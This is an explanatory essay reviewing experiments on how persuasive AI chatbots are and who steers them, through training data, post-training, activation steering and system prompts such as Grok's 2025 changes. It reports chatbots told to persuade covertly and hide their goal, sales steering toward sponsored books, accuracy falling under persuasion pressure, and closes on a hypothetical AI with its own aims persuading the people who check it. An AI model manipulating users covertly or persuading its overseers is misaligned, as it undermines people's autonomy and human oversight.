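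The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims they heard had almost no relationship to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

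This is good evidence that the AI's advantage over skilled people came mostly from how much it could write, but weaker evidence that writing more helped because it allowed more claims. The limit changed length, speed and content together, and 13 averages cannot separate influences that vary together.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of belief in conspiracy theories, reports that telling a model to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies without detectably weakening the model's persuasive effect. Telling it to argue without evidence weakened the effect sharply. Facts therefore seem to matter a great deal, at least for factual beliefs, but a moderate number may be enough. The shortened replies may still have contained more facts than a person could have typed in the same time.

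Volume is a property of the medium, like radio's reach, because any model can write faster than any person, whatever it argues for. But the researchers removed this advantage with a time delay and an instruction about length. Whoever runs a model can also limit its output this way, or tell it to write more.

### Gains from training and instructions

The broadest evidence on where AI's persuasive power comes from is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They also used an AI model, checked against professional fact-checkers, to judge the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations.

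A language model first learns from a very large amount of text. Its developer then trains it further to shape how it behaves (post-training). Finally, whoever deploys it writes instructions for it. The experiments varied all three stages, and the table gives the gain from each change, again in points on a 0–100 scale of agreement.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first training | 1.6 |
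| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, for open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for companies' own models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

The method in the third and fourth rows has two steps. The researchers first trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a given reply would move somebody's opinion. Then, at each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the best prediction. (Open-weight models are those whose parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them.)

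Outsiders believe OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were the same size. By the table's estimates, the later version's gain in persuasiveness was larger than a hundredfold increase in computing power would produce. OpenAI does not publish its post-training methods, so it is unclear whether the company made the model more persuasive on purpose or as a side effect of other changes.

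What made the models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence. The reply-choosing method also made open-weight models slightly less accurate. But the false claims don't seem to be why the models persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because models pushed to make many claims ran out of true ones.

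In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote the theory, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for it.

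Much of the models' persuasiveness in these experiments thus depended on choices by whoever trained and instructed them, who can also decide which positions they argue for. Those choices do not explain all of it, since models given the simplest instruction still moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 15.9 for the most persuasive combination the researchers could identify. The two-way format also contributed: a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

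This power need not belong only to a few companies. Choosing among replies raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Many groups could afford to do this, and no developer could stop them. In this respect, AI is less like a radio network than like the small press that a printer could carry to another cellar.

### Frontier models and campaign advertisements

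Political campaigns already have ways of persuading people, so it matters whether AI does better. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two of Anthropic's models did about as well as campaign videos. Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. That study counted how many people supported a policy, so its results are true percentage points, unlike the shifts in average agreement above.

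A conversation with an AI model raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state tuition at public colleges by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the advertisement figure comes from the earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants, because a technical fault had left the video blank. The comparison favours AI in length, since the advertisements lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the model.

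An election experiment by Lin and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2025, supports the same conclusion. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of advertisements in earlier elections. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. People are evidently harder to persuade about a presidential candidate than about a policy they have thought about less.

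In Chen and colleagues' November experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 points) and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest (11.8). But the instructions mattered at least as much as which company made the model.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
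| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These estimates have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, so most of the gaps could be chance. The drop for GPT-5 is probably real, because GPT-4.1 showed a similar one in August. It means the instruction that worked best in the 2025 experiments does not work best for every model, and it counts somewhat against the idea that more facts always persuade more. When Chen and colleagues rated the conversations for ten strategies, citing named sources and numbers had no clear relationship with how far people's views moved, while urging people to do something concrete had the strongest relationship. This is only a correlation, and a model may suggest phoning a senator because somebody already seems convinced.

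All four models are now more than a year old, and the ranking of companies may have changed since.

### Changing minds and prompting action

Two other experiments suggest that changing people's opinions and getting them to act are different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

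The versions that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

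The evidence on denunciations in Nazi Germany could not separate these two effects, because nobody knew what individual listeners thought beforehand. Signing a petition is easy and respectable, so the petition experiments are weak evidence about denunciation. But they show that a message can change what people do without changing many minds.

### How long the effects last

The effects mostly disappear over several months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, a little over half remained after five weeks.

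The experiments with debaters and canvassers had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The extra generosity towards Save the Children had also disappeared, for both AI and canvassers.

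Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That seems right, though they had not registered a plan for the follow-up in advance, and 1.9 points is small. A campaign would keep most of the effect until polling day if it talked to voters in the last week, but very little if it talked to them in spring and did not talk to them again.

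Radio broadcasts reached listeners every day. One of the main limitations of the single-conversation experiments is that they cannot show whether the effects of repeated AI conversations would add up in the same way.

### Warning users

If people resist a speaker they distrust, warning them about AI should make it less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before conversing with an AI model, some participants read a few sentences saying that AI models can sound confident without being accurate, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In the second experiment, some were also told which side the model would argue for.

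The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (margin of error: 37% to 60%). The general warning worked about as well as the specific one. Trust in AI overall fell by less than one point out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance.

The 48% figure may overstate the reduction. Warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction would be only about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently, but in both, a large part of the effect remained.

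Other results suggest that knowing about the AI is not enough to make it less persuasive. In the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, it made no difference whether the model introduced itself as an AI or as a human. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Orchinik and Rand's warning went further by giving people a reason to think the information might be selective. Another difference is that their topics were political disputes with respectable arguments on both sides, where a one-sided selection of facts can mislead even if every fact is true.

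Another problem is that the company or campaign running the chatbot would normally have to display the warning, and one that meant to manipulate people would have no reason to.

### Reasons to doubt large effects outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer, researchers pay them for their time, and the typical conversation in the debater experiments lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign that much attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the measurements suggest.

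The limited evidence on attention supports them. Chen and colleagues advertised on Facebook's parent company, Meta, offering a dollar for talking to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. In the 2026 American midterm elections, some campaigns had AI models exchange text messages with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day. But according to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied. If each voter who replied had moved by 13 points, the average shift among everyone targeted would have been about 0.2 points, before any fading.

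Chen and colleagues estimated that AI could win a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising, but their assumptions favour AI. They assumed that all of a chatbot's effect would carry over to real life, but that only 1% of an advertisement's effect in a survey would. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. The median answer was 14%, which would put the cost of advertising at about $7 a voter, much less than their estimate for AI.

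One reply is that nobody has to buy an audience for AI. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company could slant the answers they ask for. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something close to this. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their support for the policy moved by about 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

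This is probably the best evidence so far on everyday use, and it suggests that the usual experiments exaggerate the danger. Kalla thinks this is because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. The result doesn't rule out the danger, though. One economic policy may come up rarely in two months of ordinary questions, and people who ask a chatbot how to vote would hear much more. A 1-point shift can also decide a close election if a large share of voters shift in the same direction.

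The lack of competing messages in most of these experiments is a further reason for doubt. Participants heard one side and then answered the questions, which is closer to Germany in March 1933, when the opposition could not reply, than to the United States in 1936. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the effect of a model promoting a conspiracy theory. An AI model's net effect should be smaller where rival campaigns and ordinary news can answer it, unless one side has much better models or reaches many more people.

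Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in election results, but this part of the argument is weaker. Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This comparison tests AI-generated videos, which are still one-way advertisements. Polls also miss for many reasons, so a real effect of half a point would not have shown.

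In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two turns without losing any money, but they stayed for seven on average. This partly answers the objection about payment, since they do not seem to have found arguing with an AI a chore, though people who have already started a survey are not typical.

### Why these figures are not persuasion rates

The AI's 13 points and the persuasion rates for radio, such as 28% for Coughlin and 9.8% for the Nazi broadcasts of 1933, measure different things. The 13 points are a change in average agreement. If a hundred people all move from 20 to 33 on the scale, the average rises by 13 points, but none of them now supports the policy. The average rises by the same amount if 13 of them move from 0 to 100 and the rest stay where they were. A persuasion rate would count those 13 people but none of the hundred in the first case.

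Hackenburg and colleagues do report one figure that looks more like a rate. Of the participants who opposed a policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. But these percentages include people who would have given a different answer the second time anyway.

The November experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer, because it had a comparison group and everyone in it started out opposed to the position the model argued for. Among people who had opposed the policies, the models raised support by between 16.9 percentage points (Grok 4) and 26.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Everyone in the treatment group received the message and nobody in the comparison group did, so the usual formula gives a persuasion rate of at least 17% to 26%.

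The similarity between that range and Coughlin's 28% means little. Coughlin's rate is based on votes in a presidential election, after months of broadcasts that listeners chose to hear and his opponents could answer. The AI rate is based on survey answers given minutes after a single conversation that researchers paid people to have. An experiment that gives everybody the message also cannot measure the effect of audience size. A fair comparison would need something like the reception studies, using real differences in access to a persuasive model and counting real votes afterwards.

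## Who steers AI systems, and whether it shows in what they say

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models which side to argue. In everyday use, a company writes the standing instructions for its own model (the system prompt). A government can influence a model long before that by filling the web with text that it learns from. The developer chooses the training text and how to shape the model's behaviour afterwards, though the law may limit those choices. Some of the resulting slant is deliberate, but much of it is probably unintended.

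### State media in the training data

A language model learns mostly from text on the web, so a government that controls its country's media can influence models it has no legal power over. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this could happen with Chinese media in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and about 199,000 more from an app that teaches the thought of President Xi Jinping. They looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with the official articles, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

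Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy.

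Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the evidence on their models is less direct. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared the unlabelled answers. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but showed no preference when the questions were not about China. The researchers also studied 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models' answers were more likely to favour the government in the local language than in English.

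None of these results is conclusive by itself, since people may write warmly about their own country for reasons unrelated to the state. The gap between scripted and other news is the best reason to think that state control matters too. The pattern has also persisted across several generations of models. Messing (2026), who co-wrote the study, repeated the audits on current models and found that every one still gave more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

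Developers can remove such text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the makers of a model for European languages filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so Russian web pages about them mostly repeat the official position. They cite the state-media sites that Latvia's regulator has blocked, but they also filter Russian text by topic. In the Chinese figures, only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, which suggests that blocking sites is not enough. Filtering is also a way to set a model's slant, because someone has to decide which opinions count as propaganda.

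### Changing the trained model

Post-training gives a developer more direct control, though the results can go wrong. Waight and colleagues mention that Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive ones. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI and the social network X, openly wanted xAI's model Grok to be less "woke". In June 2025 he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train it on. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that second-hand smoke isn't real. It is unclear which replies xAI used, if any.

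Anyone with access to a model's parameters can also change its slant without retraining it. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used text from Congress to find a pattern in the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama 3.1, that separates Republican from Democratic language. The pattern correctly ranks a pair of texts, one of each kind, 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing it while the model was writing systematically shifted the output. A company could presumably do the same to its own model, and its published prompts would not reveal the change.

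### Grok's instructions in 2025

The system prompt is the quickest of these controls, and Grok is the best-documented case. Grok answers questions in public on X, so users soon noticed when its behaviour changed.

In February 2025 they found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or President Donald Trump spread misinformation. Czopek recounts that an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had thought the change would help. The engineer said Musk had not been involved and xAI had reversed the change.

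In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised change on 14 May had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

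Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July, which was live for 16 hours, had mistakenly restored outdated instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

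The prompts that xAI published would not have warned anyone. Willison, a programmer who follows such changes, pointed out that their history did not include the wording about offending people. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which the Office of Senator Hickenlooper published, members of Congress asked what checks xAI had introduced after May and whether tests before the release had shown any sign of antisemitism.

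Most of these explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in calling each episode a mistake. Whichever explanation is right, a few sentences changed Grok's answers within hours. The Nazis also changed German radio quickly, but they had to replace speakers and station staff. If xAI's account of February and May is right, a single employee changed Grok each time.

### What companies let their models argue

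A company can also decide which positions its model will refuse to defend. In 2025, the limits were loose for ordinary policy disputes. When Chen and colleagues told models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to argue for cheaper tuition for immigrants without legal status, or against a higher minimum wage, the models complied in every conversation. The first position is liberal and the second conservative, so the results showed no sign of one-sided refusals, though they covered only two issues. The limits are tighter for falsehoods, at least at OpenAI. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, its GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory.

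AI companies' rules on what their models refuse resemble the American broadcasters' code of 1939, which private owners also set and which determined what speakers could buy airtime for. The broadcasters published their code, but an AI company can change what its model refuses without telling anyone.

### Government powers in China, Europe and the United States

China's government has the most direct powers over AI systems. Rules that took effect there in August 2023 required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Messing compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Some of its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that in answers about lead poisoning incidents in Shaanxi province, DeepSeek's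 model supported suppressing protesting parents and justified restricting press coverage as a way to prevent panic.

These audits cannot separate the effect of the law from the effect of training data, and DeepSeek may have used more Chinese text than its rivals. Still, DeepSeek's answers in English are hard to attribute to the Chinese web alone, because other companies' models were trained on it too, and their answers are less favourable to China.

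The European Union mainly requires disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. A separate EU regulation makes political advertisers name their sponsors, but it does not govern chatbots. A company can therefore obey Article 50 and still slant its model's answers.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how much an AI label reduces a chatbot's influence. In the week before Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. It rose by 6.3 points when they also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included an instruction to conceal its goal.

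The label probably failed because it told people nothing new, since 98% or 99% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The fuller disclosure combined several pieces of information, so the experiment does not show which one mattered. This kind of disclosure also depends on whoever runs the chatbot to report its instructions honestly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

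*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* recounts that in the United States, Trump issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". As its title indicates, the order concerns the government's own use of AI, not what companies offer the public. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it simplest to adjust its model for everybody. Federal licences put American radio stations in a similar position in the 1930s.

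### Influence on people who had not asked to be persuaded

The more realistic danger is that people ask a chatbot for help or information and get a slanted answer, since few people ask one to change their minds.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied this with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books it had favoured. The last column below gives the average accuracy of those answers, with people who noticed nothing scored as zero.

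| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

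Replacing the search page with a chatbot made a difference of only 4.4 percentage points by itself, which could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. This is good evidence that control matters, but a search page could not have carried out the same instruction. The effect therefore needed both the medium and control of it, as the effect of German radio needed both exposure and slant.

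The usual persuasion-rate formula applies because the outcome is a choice, not a position on a scale. Compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the persuasive one won over 34.4 / 73.2, or 47%, of the people who would have chosen something else. The rate fell to 19% when the chatbot was told to hide its persuasion, but only 14.6% of those participants reported any bias.

People seldom have firm views about an unfamiliar book, so their political views should be harder to influence. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 Americans one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden text added to every message made one version liberal and another conservative, and the third had no added text. Participants first used the model to learn about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve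 than ordinary marriage. Most began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

On the subjects that conservatives usually favour, Democrats moved towards whichever side their model was on. The liberal model moved Republicans away from the conservative position, but the conservative model had no significant effect on them, perhaps because they already agreed with it. On subjects that liberals favour, the model without a slant moved both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal model moved them no further. A model may therefore shift opinions even when nobody has told it to.

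The participants then divided a city's spare money among four services and asked the model for comments. The table shows how much they changed their plans, in percentage points of the total, when the model's slant opposed their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
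| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes were in the direction of the model's slant, and four differed significantly from the neutral group's. About half of the participants asked the model what it would do, so its answers were closer to advice than to information. People who noticed the slant shifted as much as those who did not. That comparison is only a correlation, however, and telling people about a chatbot's bias or motives did weaken its effect in experiments.

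Smaller interventions can have some influence too:

- Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, found that chatbots that framed American defence spending in terms of particular values changed how 336 participants set the budget, without any false claims.
- Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 people write about public issues while an AI model suggested how to finish their sentences. Their own attitudes moved towards the model's position, and most were unaware of its bias. The issues included the death penalty and votes for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.
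- Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions, although nobody had designed them to persuade. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, adds that the summaries were factually accurate.

The researchers chose the topic in all these experiments, which may help explain why the effects were clearer than in Kalla's eight-week test of everyday use.

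### How few companies make the leading models

Four American companies made all seven leading models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025. The United States had about as many national radio networks in the 1930s, when a speaker the networks refused could still buy time from independent stations.

Open-weight models now have a role similar to that of those stations. The book experiment tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and two open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in how well the five persuaded people. Even if open-weight models are less capable in general, they do not seem to be much less persuasive.

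AI models may also be less independent of one another than the number of companies suggests. Developers all take much of their text from the same web, much as Germany's nine regional radio companies all took their political news from one agency. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports that, in answers to neutral questions before the European election of 2024, ChatGPT and all the search engines in the study mentioned radical-right parties more than polls, past results or media coverage would explain. They did so even in Ireland and Portugal, where such parties were weak. Shared source text may be one reason. A user who checked one service against another would have found the same slant. Political mentions were fairly rare, however, so the effect on voters may have been small.

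### Who gains from persuasive AI

In their study of debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. In one, the best systems are expensive or hard to get, so they mostly help companies, campaigns and governments that are already rich. These organisations could also use AI to replace the professional persuaders they now employ.

The second way works even when both sides have equal access. Suppose, as an invented example, that two rival campaigns pay the same price to talk to the same voters through the same model. If the model moves voters 12 points toward either side, the effects roughly cancel. But if the supplier's rules stop the model from using one side's best arguments, and its effect for that side falls to 8 points, the other side gains a net 4 points and the supplier has helped to decide the contest without taking part in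 it.

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, which covers the 2025 experiments with 19 models, reports the researchers' warning that "powerful actors with privileged access" to post-training techniques could gain a substantial advantage. The researchers add that groups with little computing power could also use the techniques, and so avoid the safeguards on the largest companies' models.

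The same low cost could help people with better aims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if skilled persuasion became cheap, a small charity or local activists might compete with much richer opponents.

I doubt that cheap persuasion would do much to even out political influence, because a persuasive model is of little use without an audience.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ far more in how much exposure they get than in how persuasive they are, and that digital platforms can keep out unwanted AI systems. The charity would still have to find the audience that the companies running the popular chatbots already have.

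Competition between AI models offers a different kind of protection. If one model leaves out an inconvenient fact, a user can ask another, so hiding the fact would take the cooperation of several companies. This is the logic of the media-capture model, and it requires AI models that differ, which they do to some extent. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found significant differences in how rival models framed everyday political questions. But competition protects only people who consult more than one model, and it fails where all the models have learned the same slant.

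A model can also lose influence if people think it is biased. The preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people were harder to persuade after reading that ChatGPT was biased against their party. This gives companies a reason to appear neutral. But the effect depends on what people believe about a model, so a politician could also make an even-handed model less persuasive by calling it biased.

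### Scarce frequencies and costly computing

Radio stations can interfere with each other's signals, which gave governments a reason to license stations and supervise what they did. AI models do not interfere with each other in this way. Training a leading model is expensive, which keeps the number of developers small but does not require a licensing authority.

The cost of building a model is also a weaker barrier than the physical limits on broadcasting were. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, which nobody could do with a transmitter. Changing an existing model's slant also takes far fewer resources than building a model, as the Llama experiment with 6,400 articles showed. A government would therefore find it harder to silence every rival model than the Nazis found it to control a few dozen stations. But it could still pressure the few companies whose chatbots most people use, and that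 might be enough.

### Public broadcasts and private conversations

Everyone who tuned in to Hitler or Coughlin heard the same words, and opponents could quote them the next day. Researchers can still count the speakers on Weimar radio or classify Coughlin's transcripts. Chatbot conversations, however, are private and all different. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 transcripts from nearly 19,000 conversations, because the rest often contained personal data and could have helped someone train a more persuasive model.

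People noticed Grok's failures quickly largely because it was posting in public. The same instructions in a private chatbot might have gone unnoticed for longer. A rule like the American equal-opportunity law would also be hard to enforce, since no candidate could listen to what a chatbot was telling millions of voters.

AI is easier to check than radio in one respect, though, because an auditor can ask a model the same question a thousand times, in several languages, and compare its answers with those of rival models. Waight and colleagues used 6,051 prompts in their international comparison. Such audits have to be detailed, because a model that is liberal on average may be conservative on a particular subject. The results also depend on the company giving auditors the same model and instructions as everyone else, which outsiders cannot easily confirm.

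### A system that writes the message

A radio network chose its speakers, but the speakers or their staff wrote the words. Whoever controls an AI system also influences the wording, including in messages that other people send under their own names. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) had 2,939 writers compose paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from a leading model. The help distorted how readers saw the writers and their views. The researchers also trained a system to steer the models towards text that preserved the writer's position, so a developer can use this control to reduce distortion as well as to cause it.

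This gives the controller of an AI system more influence over content than a radio network had, but less precision. A propaganda minister could read a script before the broadcast, but nobody reads a chatbot's answers before its users do, so a company can only set general tendencies and hope they produce what it wants.

### Slant that no controller intended

The people who control an AI system often don't get the answers they want from it. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, Musk complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing answers and praise for Hitler. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a post in which he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The result was arguably not wholly unintended, since the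 instructions had invited Grok to offend people. But Musk presumably did not want it to praise Hitler, and it did so even though he owned the company, the model and the network it was posting on.

More recent evidence supports this. Messing's audits in 2026 found that American companies' models still favoured the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English, which those companies have no obvious reason to want. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been indirect, and that even the Chinese state has not intended it. Models can also fail to follow simple instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to write about as much as a human debater, some kept writing too much and others too little, so the researchers had to reset the targets every day.

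A radio speaker could defy a network, as Coughlin defied CBS, but the network knew whom to remove, and the transmitter never altered what a speaker said. In Germany, knowing who controlled the stations was enough to predict which side the broadcasts would take. Knowing what an AI model's controller wants is a useful guide, but somebody still has to test what the model tells people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system with its own aims could use persuasion on the people who check it. Their experiments did not test this, because the researchers assigned the positions the models argued for. The unintended slant in the audits seems to come from training data and badly chosen instructions, and it is not evidence that any model was pursuing a political goal.
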